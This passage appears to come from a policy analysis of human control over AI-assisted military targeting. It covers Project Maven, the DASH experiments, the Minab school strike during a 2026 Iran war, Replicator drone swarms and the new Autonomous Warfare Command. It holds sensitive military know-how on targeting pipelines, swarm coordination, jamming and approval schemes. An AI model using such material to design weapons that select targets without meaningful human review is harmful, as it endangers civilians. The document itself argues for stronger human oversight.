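Suppose a drone flies over a missile launcher parked under some trees. The table shows what would happen at each stage in Maven, according to published accounts of the system.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it | Usually nothing yet |
| Identify | Labels it and shows radar signals, communications and other images from the same place | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
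| Select | May suggest it as a target and rank it against others | Officers decide whether it is lawful and worth attacking |
| Match | Ranks the available aircraft and launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel | An officer chooses one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Passes the order to the unit | The unit carries it out |
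| Assess | Gathers new images and stores the results | Analysts judge what the strike hit |

A human is in the loop at more than one point, but the software influences each decision. Analysts may never look at a vehicle that the software missed, and an officer choosing from a ranked list will probably start at the top.

The value of the analyst's check depends partly on the software's accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since, but at 60 percent a human check is clearly useful. Maven would mislabel 40 of every 100 objects, and an analyst who corrected half of those errors would have to wrongly change 20 of the 60 correct labels to cancel the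 benefit.

Targeting staffs call the launcher a dynamic target because they find it during the fighting. They choose deliberate targets, usually buildings or bases, in advance. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers explained that the military has compiled lists of deliberate targets over decades, with lawyers examining them. Reviewers then check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Deliberate targets allow much more time for judgment, but the important judgment may have been made years earlier.

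### Twenty people and 1,000 decisions

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practiced finding, checking and ranking targets and assigning them to units, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. Software developers worked alongside them in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, for example, the developers could improve it quickly.

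Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient targeting cell in American history. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000. But this compares an exercise with a war, and an exercise against practice targets can't show how often a team would have attacked the wrong people.

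The same study gives the Army's next goal as 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. People sometimes combine the two figures. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get

20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. But the study does not report that the 20-person team reached this rate. The 1,000 decisions were something Army leaders hoped that firing units would achieve, so the 72 seconds are only an illustration of what the goal could mean.

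The time available for each target also depends on how the team divides the work. If an analyst and an officer must both check every target, they get 36 seconds each. C4ISRNET quotes another version of the goal from the same study, in which the system and its soldiers help "a commander" make 1,000 decisions an hour. A commander who personally made all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. Giving each decision ten minutes of one person's time would take 167 people, still far fewer than 2,000, so the Army could keep much of the staff reduction and still allow time for a real check.

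The time spent on each candidate can also vary widely around the average. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 candidates are obviously not targets, and the team dismisses each of them in 10 seconds. That leaves more than ten minutes for each of the other 100. A fast team can therefore still be careful if it spends its time on the cases that need it. The risk is that it will spend too little time on a hard case because the case looks easy.

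### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has compared AI tools and human staffs more directly in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, DASH-2, took place in Las Vegas in 2025 (Henley 2025). The task was to match a set of targets with the available forces and plan strikes on them.

The AI tools generated options in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many as human-only teams. Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rated their accuracy as on par with the human teams', after only two weeks of development. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious at a conference soon afterwards. He said the tools were about 400 times faster but not all their plans would have worked, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than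 Humans Can*. Both accounts can be true, because people also produce plans that don't work.

Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander who spent 10 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to read them. Software would therefore have to select the few that the commander sees, and that selection might matter more than the commander's final choice.

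DASH-3, in the fall of 2025, had a stronger result. Planners from the United States, Canada and Britain and AI tools from six developers worked on problems such as planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled Navy ship (Indian Defense News, *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners*, 2026). The planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable (Air Force Test Center, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The Air Force's team saw no hallucinations this time, whereas other recent Air Force tests had subtle errors (Breaking Defense, 2026).

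The 97 percent figure is for the best tools, while the 48 percent figure is for people in general, so the gap would be smaller for an average tool. But even a much weaker tool would have beaten the people on both speed and quality. This counts against the expectation that human planners can improve on the software's plans by competing with it at the same task.

These results compare machines with people, despite the experiment's name, so they do not test Work's claim that a human-machine team beats a machine alone. Of 100 plans from the best tools, three would be bad. A reviewer who caught two of them but also rejected two good plans would cancel out the benefit. Rejecting a good plan may do little harm, though, since the software can produce another in under a minute.

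"Viable" is also a limited standard. The tools accounted for fuel, timing, routes, force mix and risk, but a plan can be sound on all of these and still call for attacking something a wiser commander would leave alone. DASH-3 strongly supports letting software write the plans, but it provides little evidence about who should choose the aims and decide what risks to civilians are acceptable.

### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

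The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. Stanley told a conference in September that the total reached 13,000 in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total for one month. Reporters have also linked Claude, through a Palantir system they did not identify, to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, earlier in the year.

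These numbers do not by themselves show that approval was a formality. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means about 14 an hour. With 20 people on duty at all times, there would have been 84 minutes of staff time for each target, or 29 minutes at the first day's pace. The real staff was surely much larger. But officers must also have reviewed candidates they did not strike. If there were ten of those for each target struck, the 20 people would have had less than eight minutes per candidate. No one outside the military can do this calculation properly, because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or how many targets they rejected.

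The first day's number is also less dramatic than it seems, because staffs had chosen many of the targets well before the war. Albergotti explains that the military has mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Speed matters a great deal for those, since a mobile launcher can drive away, but less for a building that has stood in the same place for years, unless the attack depends on surprise.

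By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran. This weakens the argument that staff had to hurry because there were so many targets. If they could get through nearly the whole list in a few months and the war still continued, they could probably have spent longer on some targets.

### The school in Minab

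On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts reach about 180. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, but officials have told several news organizations that American forces carried out the strike. Cooper later testified that the strike "correlated" with an American attack.

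The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed new public entrances, a sports field and walls painted pink and blue. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as a military target when the agency passed them to Central Command. Years earlier, an analyst had written a note about changes at the site. But the note never reached the people planning the strike, partly because the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized.

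Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had gathered the intelligence and reviewed the satellite images. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have found the school. Later articles summarizing Bloomberg's reporting are less favorable to the software. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigators found old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes.

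These accounts fit together fairly well and suggest that people put a wrong entry in a database and did not correct it, Maven passed it on as a target, and reviewers trusted what they saw. If so, the main problem was outdated information rather than someone having only 72 seconds. The reviewers may have had a day or two, but they were checking the target against the same information that had put it on the list. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and he may well be right, but that decision did little to protect the children.

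In a sense, the strike was also a failure of the data sharing that JADC2 was supposed to provide, because a network connecting the analyst's note to the target list could have saved the school. Since then, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, draw on more public information and help analysts work out whether civilians are using a building. But Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so a person still has to notice the flag and act on it.

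The military had cut back on people who did this kind of checking. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a program begun in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that American forces had previously improved their targeting by using several sources of intelligence and teams that advised on civilians nearby. Faster software makes such people more useful, because planners have less time to find things out for themselves.

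In May, Cooper said the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end". The Pentagon still had not published the findings in late November, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

### Better-informed people or a formality

The Pentagon argues that software takes over the tedious work and leaves people more time to think. Cukor said that before Maven his analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that was roughly right, an hour of work included about 108 seconds of analysis. An analyst who has 72 seconds with all the data already on the screen would then do two-thirds as much analysis as one who previously had an hour. On these figures, a shorter decision is not always a worse one, though analysts probably also learned something while collecting the data.

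Cooper officially promised in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and said AI would cut work that took hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Stanley described AI as a way to make better decisions faster, in almost the same words Work had used in 2015. There is a good argument for this view, since a commander who can see the radar data, satellite images and positions of friendly troops together should be less likely to make some mistakes, such as attacking an American unit.

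Critics reply that the military will use the time it saves to strike more targets. An analyst who saves 50 minutes could spend them checking a target more carefully or handling several more targets, and the incentives seem to favor more targets. General Michael Kurilla, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began the exercises, judged the developers by how efficient they made targeting. In Iran, officials talked mostly about how many targets they had struck. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that operators had very little time to check each target, though he did not give a figure.

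Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Maven's founding director, also warned Albergotti that people could come to depend too much on the machine and cut short "critical human review". Laboratory findings on automation bias give his concern some support, and Minab probably does too, if the later reports are accurate.

More strikes can also mean more mistakes, even if each strike is more accurate. A force that halves its error rate but strikes ten times as many targets makes five times as many errors, so the improved accuracy would not reduce the number of civilians it killed by mistake. Striking the additional targets may still be right if it ends the war sooner.

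Earlier operations provide only weak evidence on whether Maven reduced harm to civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack. It killed two men and badly wounded a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and did not publish a second review. If he was telling the truth, people misidentified the men in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

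Shabibi also compared civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using data from the monitoring group Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The figures do not show that Maven was responsible, because shortly before it arrived President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which changed the rules for strikes. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that outsiders rarely know which strikes involved AI. But the figures also do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for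 civilians.

### How to tell the two apart

The most obvious test of human approval is how often people reject what the software suggests. If they approve everything, something is probably wrong. But the rejection rate is not enough, because people can reject suggestions they should have approved.

A better test would be to plant known mistakes among the targets in an exercise. Suppose the 18th Airborne Corps reviewed 1,000 suggested targets, including 50 schools, farms and friendly vehicles planted by the organizers. One team rejects 40 targets, all of them planted. Another team rejects 40 more or less at random and catches only about two of the planted ones. Both teams have a rejection rate of 4 percent, but only the first is exercising judgment. The organizers could then repeat the exercise with 72 seconds per target, then five minutes, then twenty. If extra time helped people catch many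 more of the mistakes, the Army would know how many they were missing by working quickly. If it made no difference, the reviewers would need better information.

The planted mistakes should include some that are already in the official database, as the Minab error was. Otherwise, the exercise would mainly test whether people can spot errors such as a mislabeled truck in a video. The Air Force could also add a missing comparison to the next DASH experiment by having some planners review the tools' plans and checking whether the planners' final choices were better than the tools' first choices.

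Records from real operations would help too. Maven handles requests and approvals digitally and can store damage assessments, so the military should be able to reconstruct how long an officer spent on a target, which other sources the officer opened and whether the strike hit the intended target. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decided. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

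Outsiders are unlikely to see such records soon. In November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, which now runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Experts urged it to share more information with the public, as it had under its old name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The Pentagon may also lack the staff to study the question itself. The GAO found that the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, the month the war began (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

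## Replicator and its successors: mass-produced autonomous drones

Officially, officers using Maven approve strikes one at a time. Several thousand armed drones would make that harder, because the drones looking for targets could outnumber the people checking what they find, and an enemy could jam the radio links that carry the approvals. The Pentagon set out to buy such a force in 2023 through an initiative named Replicator. Its leaders have justified the drones mainly by China's numerical advantage and the price of weapons, and have said much less about who would choose the targets.

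### Thousands of drones in two years

Kathleen Hicks, who held Robert Work's former post of Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She told a defense industry conference that China's biggest military advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." According to Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023), she promised to answer with systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The systems would be autonomous and "attritable", meaning cheap enough for a commander to accept losing them. The military would get "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025.

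Replicator differed from Work's offset strategy, which avoided matching the opponent's numbers, because Hicks wanted to counter China's mass "with mass of our own". Work also wanted autonomy mostly to help people make better decisions, while Replicator needed it because there would be more weapons than people to operate them. David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, made a similar argument in *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a Brookings Institution panel discussion held in the month of Replicator's deadline. He said that China could out-produce the United States and that technology no longer gave the Americans a great advantage, so autonomy was "a way to make yourself bigger than you are". He added that the purpose was to let people do more over a larger area, not to replace them.

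Hicks gave more detail in a second speech on 6 September. She imagined solar-powered pods of sensors floating at sea, ground robots carrying supplies or scouting ahead, satellites launched scores at a time, and flocks of aircraft flying a range of missions. Many of these would not need weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she also promised to create no new bureaucracy and request no new money for fiscal year 2024.

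*Move Fast and Scale*, a history that Hicks published with her former speechwriter, Sherman, in June 2026, describes Replicator as a way to reform how the Pentagon buys things. Hicks's small team first called it a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". They chose drones because the services had neglected them for decades. The Navy, for example, had spent years planning a carrier-based attack drone but ended up with one that refuels other aircraft. Hicks told few people about Replicator before the speech so that nobody could weaken it.

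In this history, "speed" means how quickly weapons are bought and delivered. Hicks and Sherman explain in detail how officials found the money and shortened approvals, but they do not discuss how a person would approve an attack.

### What the Pentagon bought

Hicks approved a first batch of systems in December 2023, and the military received some of them in May 2024. She approved a second batch that summer. The Pentagon has kept part of the list secret, but T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed this phase of Replicator, named several systems at the Brookings panel. They included two loitering weapons, the Switchblade 600 for the Army and the Altius-600 for the Marine Corps. Replicator also bought small surveillance drones for the Army, helped the Navy buy uncrewed boats and sped up an Air Force project to make long-range strikes cheaper.

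"Autonomous" was a loose label for these systems. The surveillance drones were not weapons, and according to Anduril, an Altius still needed an operator's approval for its final attack.

The drones also needed software to coordinate them. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) said the second batch included "integrated software enablers" that would make other Replicator systems more autonomous and resilient. Hicks and Sherman list command and control, communications that could survive attack, and software to let different kinds of drones work together.

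In a simple version of such teamwork, one drone might detect a missile launcher and send its position to the others. Each drone works out how soon it could get there, how much battery it would have left and whether its warhead is suitable. The best-placed drone takes the job, and if the enemy shoots it down, the next-best takes over. Nobody has to steer the drones, but the designers still have to decide whether a person must approve the launcher as a target before any drone takes the job.

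Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, said that everyone had thought first about hardware, but that the real challenge turned out to be software. Thousands of drones would be of little help to a commander who had to direct each one. Allen said the team spent about six months just gathering the military's scattered data in a few places where developers could use it.

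Kumar thought the technology became much more complex above about 30 drones. One reason may be the number of relationships between them, since 30 drones form 435 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Designers can reduce the burden by having each drone communicate only with its neighbors, but then no drone, and perhaps no person, has a complete picture of what the group is doing.

### How many arrived

Allen said that by the time he left, around June 2025, the military had received "hundreds" of drones and had "thousands more on contract". Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office that January, but that they cannot say whether it met the August deadline.

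Replicator very probably did not deliver thousands of drones by its deadline. Production would have had to rise extremely quickly to go from hundreds to thousands in about two months. Hicks and Sherman report that in September The Wall Street Journal cited "delays" as one reason the Pentagon had moved the work to another office. Hicks and Sherman had strong reason to announce a success, but nine months after the deadline they still had no public confirmation of one.

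Hicks and Sherman put much of the emphasis on Congress, which passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so spending largely stayed at the previous year's level. Kumar and Allen talked more about software, data and small companies that had never built anything in large numbers. Kumar said some of the riskier designs had not achieved everything they needed to in two years. All four are insiders defending their own work, but their explanations are compatible. The software delay matters more for human control, because a drone that cannot coordinate with others needs its own operator.

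The drones were also not very cheap. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years, which would have been about $333,000 per system if it had produced 3,000, including a share of the software. Kumar compared American drones at $150,000 to $200,000 with a newer one, copied from Iran's Shahed and meant to cost $10,000 to $50,000.

Replicator did give some units their first modern drones. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had none when he took command. A year later, the drones were among his most lethal weapons, and his staff spent about an hour telling the Replicator office what was still wrong with them.

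### A human "responsible" for force

In September 2023 Hicks said of lethal drones, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," as quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023). She added that the military's policy on autonomous weapons was clear and well established.

When asked whether Replicator's systems were weapons, she replied that the terms "system" and "weapon" were "not synonymous" and that the systems had many other uses. Public Citizen's *ADA2 Killer Robots Letter* called this "strategic ambiguity" and asked the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons altogether.

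Hicks's wording is weaker than Work's. In office, Work said that a human would make any offensive decision to kill. By 2020 he had loosened this to a human deciding what target, type of target or group of targets to attack. Both of Work's versions require a person to decide something about the target, while Hicks's requires only that a person be responsible. An officer who sends 200 drones to hunt ships for six hours is responsible for whatever they sink, even if nobody knew that a particular ship was there.

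Her statement was at least accurate. It fits Directive 3000.09 and avoids the common mistake of claiming that policy requires a human in the loop. Responsibility can also make commanders more careful, if someone investigates when a drone hits the wrong target.

Her officials were somewhat more specific. Allen said that commanders would still exercise appropriate judgment and that he was "not particularly worried about Terminators". He thought AI handled situations unlike its training data badly, and that such situations were common in war, so the human decision to send a drone to kill a tank would matter more as machines took over the rest of the attack. That is a good argument for human control if the person has a particular tank in mind, but if the order is to kill any tank the drone can find, the machine chooses the target, which is the kind of decision Allen thought it would make badly.

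Kumar was less certain. The Pentagon already had thousands of drones on order when she listed "where is there appropriate human judgment" among the questions that would probably take longest to resolve.

### Why many drones are harder to control than one wingman

A pilot directing two Collaborative Combat Aircraft has a few shots to approve and is often close enough to keep a radio link with them. Berger called this kind of teaming a step toward machines that team with one another. "It's great when you can see the wingman and it's a drone," he said, but he asked where the person would fit among groups of robots with no wingman.

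Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, has talked of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape". If the United States launched 200 one-way attack drones at an invasion fleet there, people would have to approve at most 200 attacks, because each drone can attack only once. At 30 seconds per review, this would take one person 100 minutes or ten people 10 minutes. If the reviewers also rejected four ships for every one they approved, ten people would need 50 minutes and fifty people would need 10.

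The number of drones alone therefore makes human approval expensive but not impossible. At Work's figure of over $100,000 a year for each service member, fifty reviewers would cost at least $5 million a year, while two hundred drones at $30,000 each would cost $6 million. The drones also cannot wait long. Allen said battery life sometimes decides how useful a drone is, because it determines how long the drone can circle.

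Hiring more operators does not help if jamming blocks their messages. Partial jamming is also a bigger problem for a large group of drones than for a single one. A link slowed to the speed of a dial-up modem can send a 50-kilobyte picture of a ship in about 7 seconds, which is fine for one drone, but 200 drones sharing that link would need about 24 minutes to send one picture each.

A drone that loses its link entirely has to stop, go back or continue by itself. Stopping could mean landing, crashing into the sea or destroying its own warhead. Losing one $30,000 drone costs little, which is a good reason to prefer stopping to a doubtful attack. Going back makes sense for a surveillance drone or a boat, but a one-way attack drone may not have enough battery to return, and someone would have to handle the live warhead when it landed.

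Jamming one wingman removes only that aircraft's missiles, but a single jammer could make every drone within its range abort at once. Commanders can accept losing a few cheap drones but not a whole attack, so they have a stronger reason to let a swarm continue after losing contact than to let a single wingman do so.

Large numbers also make an attack harder to cancel. Suppose officers discover that one of the ships is carrying refugees, and each drone has a 95 percent chance of receiving the order to stop. A single drone would probably get the order, but about ten out of 200 would miss it. The drones could relay the order to one another. Alternatively, each could attack only while it kept receiving permission, but then jamming would keep all of them from attacking.

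Ukrainians and Russians have found a way to avoid jamming while keeping a person in control. Allen said most of the small piloted drones in Ukraine were now "wire-guided, weirdly". Their pilots send commands through a cable, so radio jammers cannot block them. But the cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

Software can also take over only for the last part of an attack. Allen expected that by about 2027 a small drone would be able to hit the track of a tank, its weak point, almost every time. In 2025, the chip for this would have doubled the price of a $1,000 drone. If a pilot has already chosen the tank, letting the software aim at the track gives up very little human control and makes jamming in the last few seconds much less effective.

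### What designers can leave to a person

Designers have several options between approving every attack and letting the drones hunt freely.

| Method | What a person chooses | What the drones choose | What they can do without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each attack | Every target | Route and timing | Hold fire unless a person has already approved the target |
| Approval for a group | A particular convoy or flotilla | Which drone hits which vehicle or ship | Finish attacking that group until the order expires |
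| List of fixed targets | Particular buildings or sites, before launch | Route, order and timing | Attack the listed places |
| Types of target within limits | Types, area and time | Every individual target | Keep hunting until time runs out |

Approving a group of targets together works well when the group is easy to recognize. An officer who has looked at 20 landing ships can let the software divide them among 40 drones. The officer doesn't choose which ship each drone hits, but usually has little reason to care. Ships can scatter as tanks do, though, so the approval should expire quickly if the drones lose sight of the group.

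Drones given a list of fixed targets need no communications link, but without one they can't receive updates when something changes. If a list like the one used for the strike in Minab included a school, a drone that worked perfectly would still hit the school.

Limits on type, area and time leave the most to the machine. A weapon that hunts this way needs the directive's senior review. How much the limits protect anyone depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the drones search a square of sea 20 kilometers on each side that contains 20 fishing boats, and the software mistakes a fishing boat for a landing ship 2 percent of the time. If one drone looks at each boat once, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

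20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

With a swarm, though, many drones may look at the same boat. If 20 drones each look once, make independent errors and can each attack alone, the chance that at least one of them attacks a given boat is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent,

so the swarm would attack six or seven of the 20 boats. Software that seems accurate in a test of one drone could be very dangerous in a large group.

Better coordination could reverse this. If three drones had to examine each boat and at least two had to agree before an attack, each boat's risk of being attacked by mistake would be only about 0.12 percent if the drones' errors were independent. But the drones would probably run the same software and see the boat in the same weather, so they would often make the same mistake and the benefit would be smaller. Even so, requiring agreement might protect a fishing boat better than a tired person with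 30 seconds to look at a picture.

A person can also use local knowledge, for example by ending the search before dawn, when the fishing fleet goes out. This makes the choice of area and time a real decision, but only if the area is much smaller than the whole strait and someone knows what is usually there.

Having a person approve a group of targets, with an order that expires, is probably the best compromise for most attacks on moving targets. It requires fewer approvals and lets the drones keep operating through short periods of jamming, while a person still chooses the specific group to attack. Whichever method the military prefers, it has to design the drones for that method before the fighting starts, and decide how many operators to train, how long an order lasts and what a drone does when its link fails. The organization that buys the drones therefore makes many of the decisions about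 human control.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

By September 2025, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new division of Special Operations Command, had taken over the drone part of Replicator. A separate task force took over Replicator 2, which bought defenses against drones.

Much more money became available in July 2025, when Congress passed a law that included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Based on the law's other budget lines, Hicks and Sherman estimate that it provided $4 billion to $8 billion to expand the kinds of systems Replicator had bought, though they do not expect the Pentagon to confirm any figure. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had proposed $5 billion a year.

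The public knows little about how the drones perform or how people control them. Paparo said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it "in secure spaces where we can do our maximum learning". Holding the exercises in secret is a sensible way to keep details from China, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether one person was controlling five drones or fifty, or what the drones did when they lost contact. In June 2026, Senator Gallego asked whether DAWG had staff working to reduce civilian harm, which was a reasonable question because the answer would be useless to an enemy.

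Meanwhile, similar drones were entering service. In November 2025, Central Command had a squadron of cheap one-way attack drones, called LUCAS, at a base in its area. The Pentagon later said that another program, Drone Dominance, had delivered thousands of "robotic systems" to the Middle East for the war with Iran (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). That term could include anything from attack drones to scouts.

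In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare was coming soon (DefenseScoop's *SAWC*). It would have been part of an existing command, but five months later he announced something much larger.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), a headquarters under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would create a smaller command to work with it (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also wanted it to have "service-like authorities", which would give it some of the authority the Army and Navy have to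 buy equipment.

He gave a team called Project Agincourt a year to prepare the command. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader who was running DIU, leads it as chief executive, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed uncrewed systems, is chief operating officer. The name refers to the battle of 1415 in which English archers helped defeat a larger French army. Hegseth compared their longbows to cheap drones that can defeat expensive weapons. Longbows were cheap, but the comparison leaves out the years of practice archers needed to use them well.

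West and Strasiser set out a timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a one-page memo on 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They planned to direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

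Congress has to authorize a new combatant command. West and Strasiser wrote that if it does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could presumably put much of the work under one office, but Congress would lose its best opportunity to attach conditions, such as regular reports on how people control the drones.

One of those conditions could concern testing. DefenseScoop reported that a proposed Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command would have special authority over tests and evaluation and limited authority to buy equipment. Users who test a drone can find problems quickly, as the Army brigade did with its long list of complaints. But a command that has promised to deliver drones fast has a reason to pass them. The arrangement would be safer if testers outside the command could still stop a drone from entering service.

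### What the official reasons leave out

According to the memo, AutoWarCom's approved mission is to lead the Pentagon in autonomous warfare. The command will bring together the military and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", put adaptation into practice and provide lasting combat power "while winning the cost exchange".

The cost exchange compares what each side spends. If an enemy fires a $1 million interceptor at each of 100 drones costing $30,000 apiece, it spends $100 million to destroy $3 million of drones. The attacker wins this exchange even if the enemy shoots down every drone. An enemy with $5,000 interceptors would spend only $500,000 and win instead, so both sides have to keep finding cheaper weapons.

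None of this requires a drone to choose its own target. But judging attacks by their cost exchange discourages spending on operators, better radios and sensors good enough to tell a fishing boat from a landing ship. A commander judged on that measure could reasonably cut all three, and could easily reduce human control without ever deciding to. Any such calculation should at least include the harm done by hitting the wrong boat.

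In the speech, Hegseth justified the command by saying that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the command as an answer to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. This argument is about how quickly engineers can change a drone after soldiers find a problem, not how quickly anyone decides to fire.

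Allen said that Ukrainians update their drone software in days or weeks, compared with months or years at the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 requires new checks after software changes. If a weapon originally needed senior review, it needs another when its algorithms change substantially. If engineers substantially changed such a drone's targeting software every week, three senior officials would face 52 reviews a year for one weapon. They would have to delay the updates, approve them without much thought or find a faster way to test them. Automated tests could help a great deal if they included difficult cases such as fishing boats and damaged vehicles.

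The mission statement does not mention human control or the speed of decisions in combat. Hegseth's published remarks about the command do not address who would choose targets, although he presented the command partly as a response to advances in AI-enabled targeting. When asked whether the military should equip its people with AI or replace them with autonomous systems, he answered "both" and praised AI for greatly increasing "the speed of sensing" (GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*). Faster sensing could leave people more time to decide, so his praise for it is not an argument for removing them.

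The silence does not prove that the Pentagon wants drones to choose their own targets, because a mission statement is short and the directive applies to the new command whether or not West and Strasiser mention it. But Work repeatedly brought up the limits on lethal machines when he promoted his strategy, and Hicks had an answer ready when people asked. A command with "autonomous warfare" in its name has more need to state those limits than Work or Hicks did.

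The number of operators the services train in their new robotics careers may be a better indication than a written policy of whether a person will approve each attack. With one operator for every five drones, an operator who spends 30 seconds on each attack can approve all five in two and a half minutes. Approving attacks by 200 drones would take the same operator an hour and 40 minutes, and most of the drones would run out of battery before then.

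## The 2026 dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons

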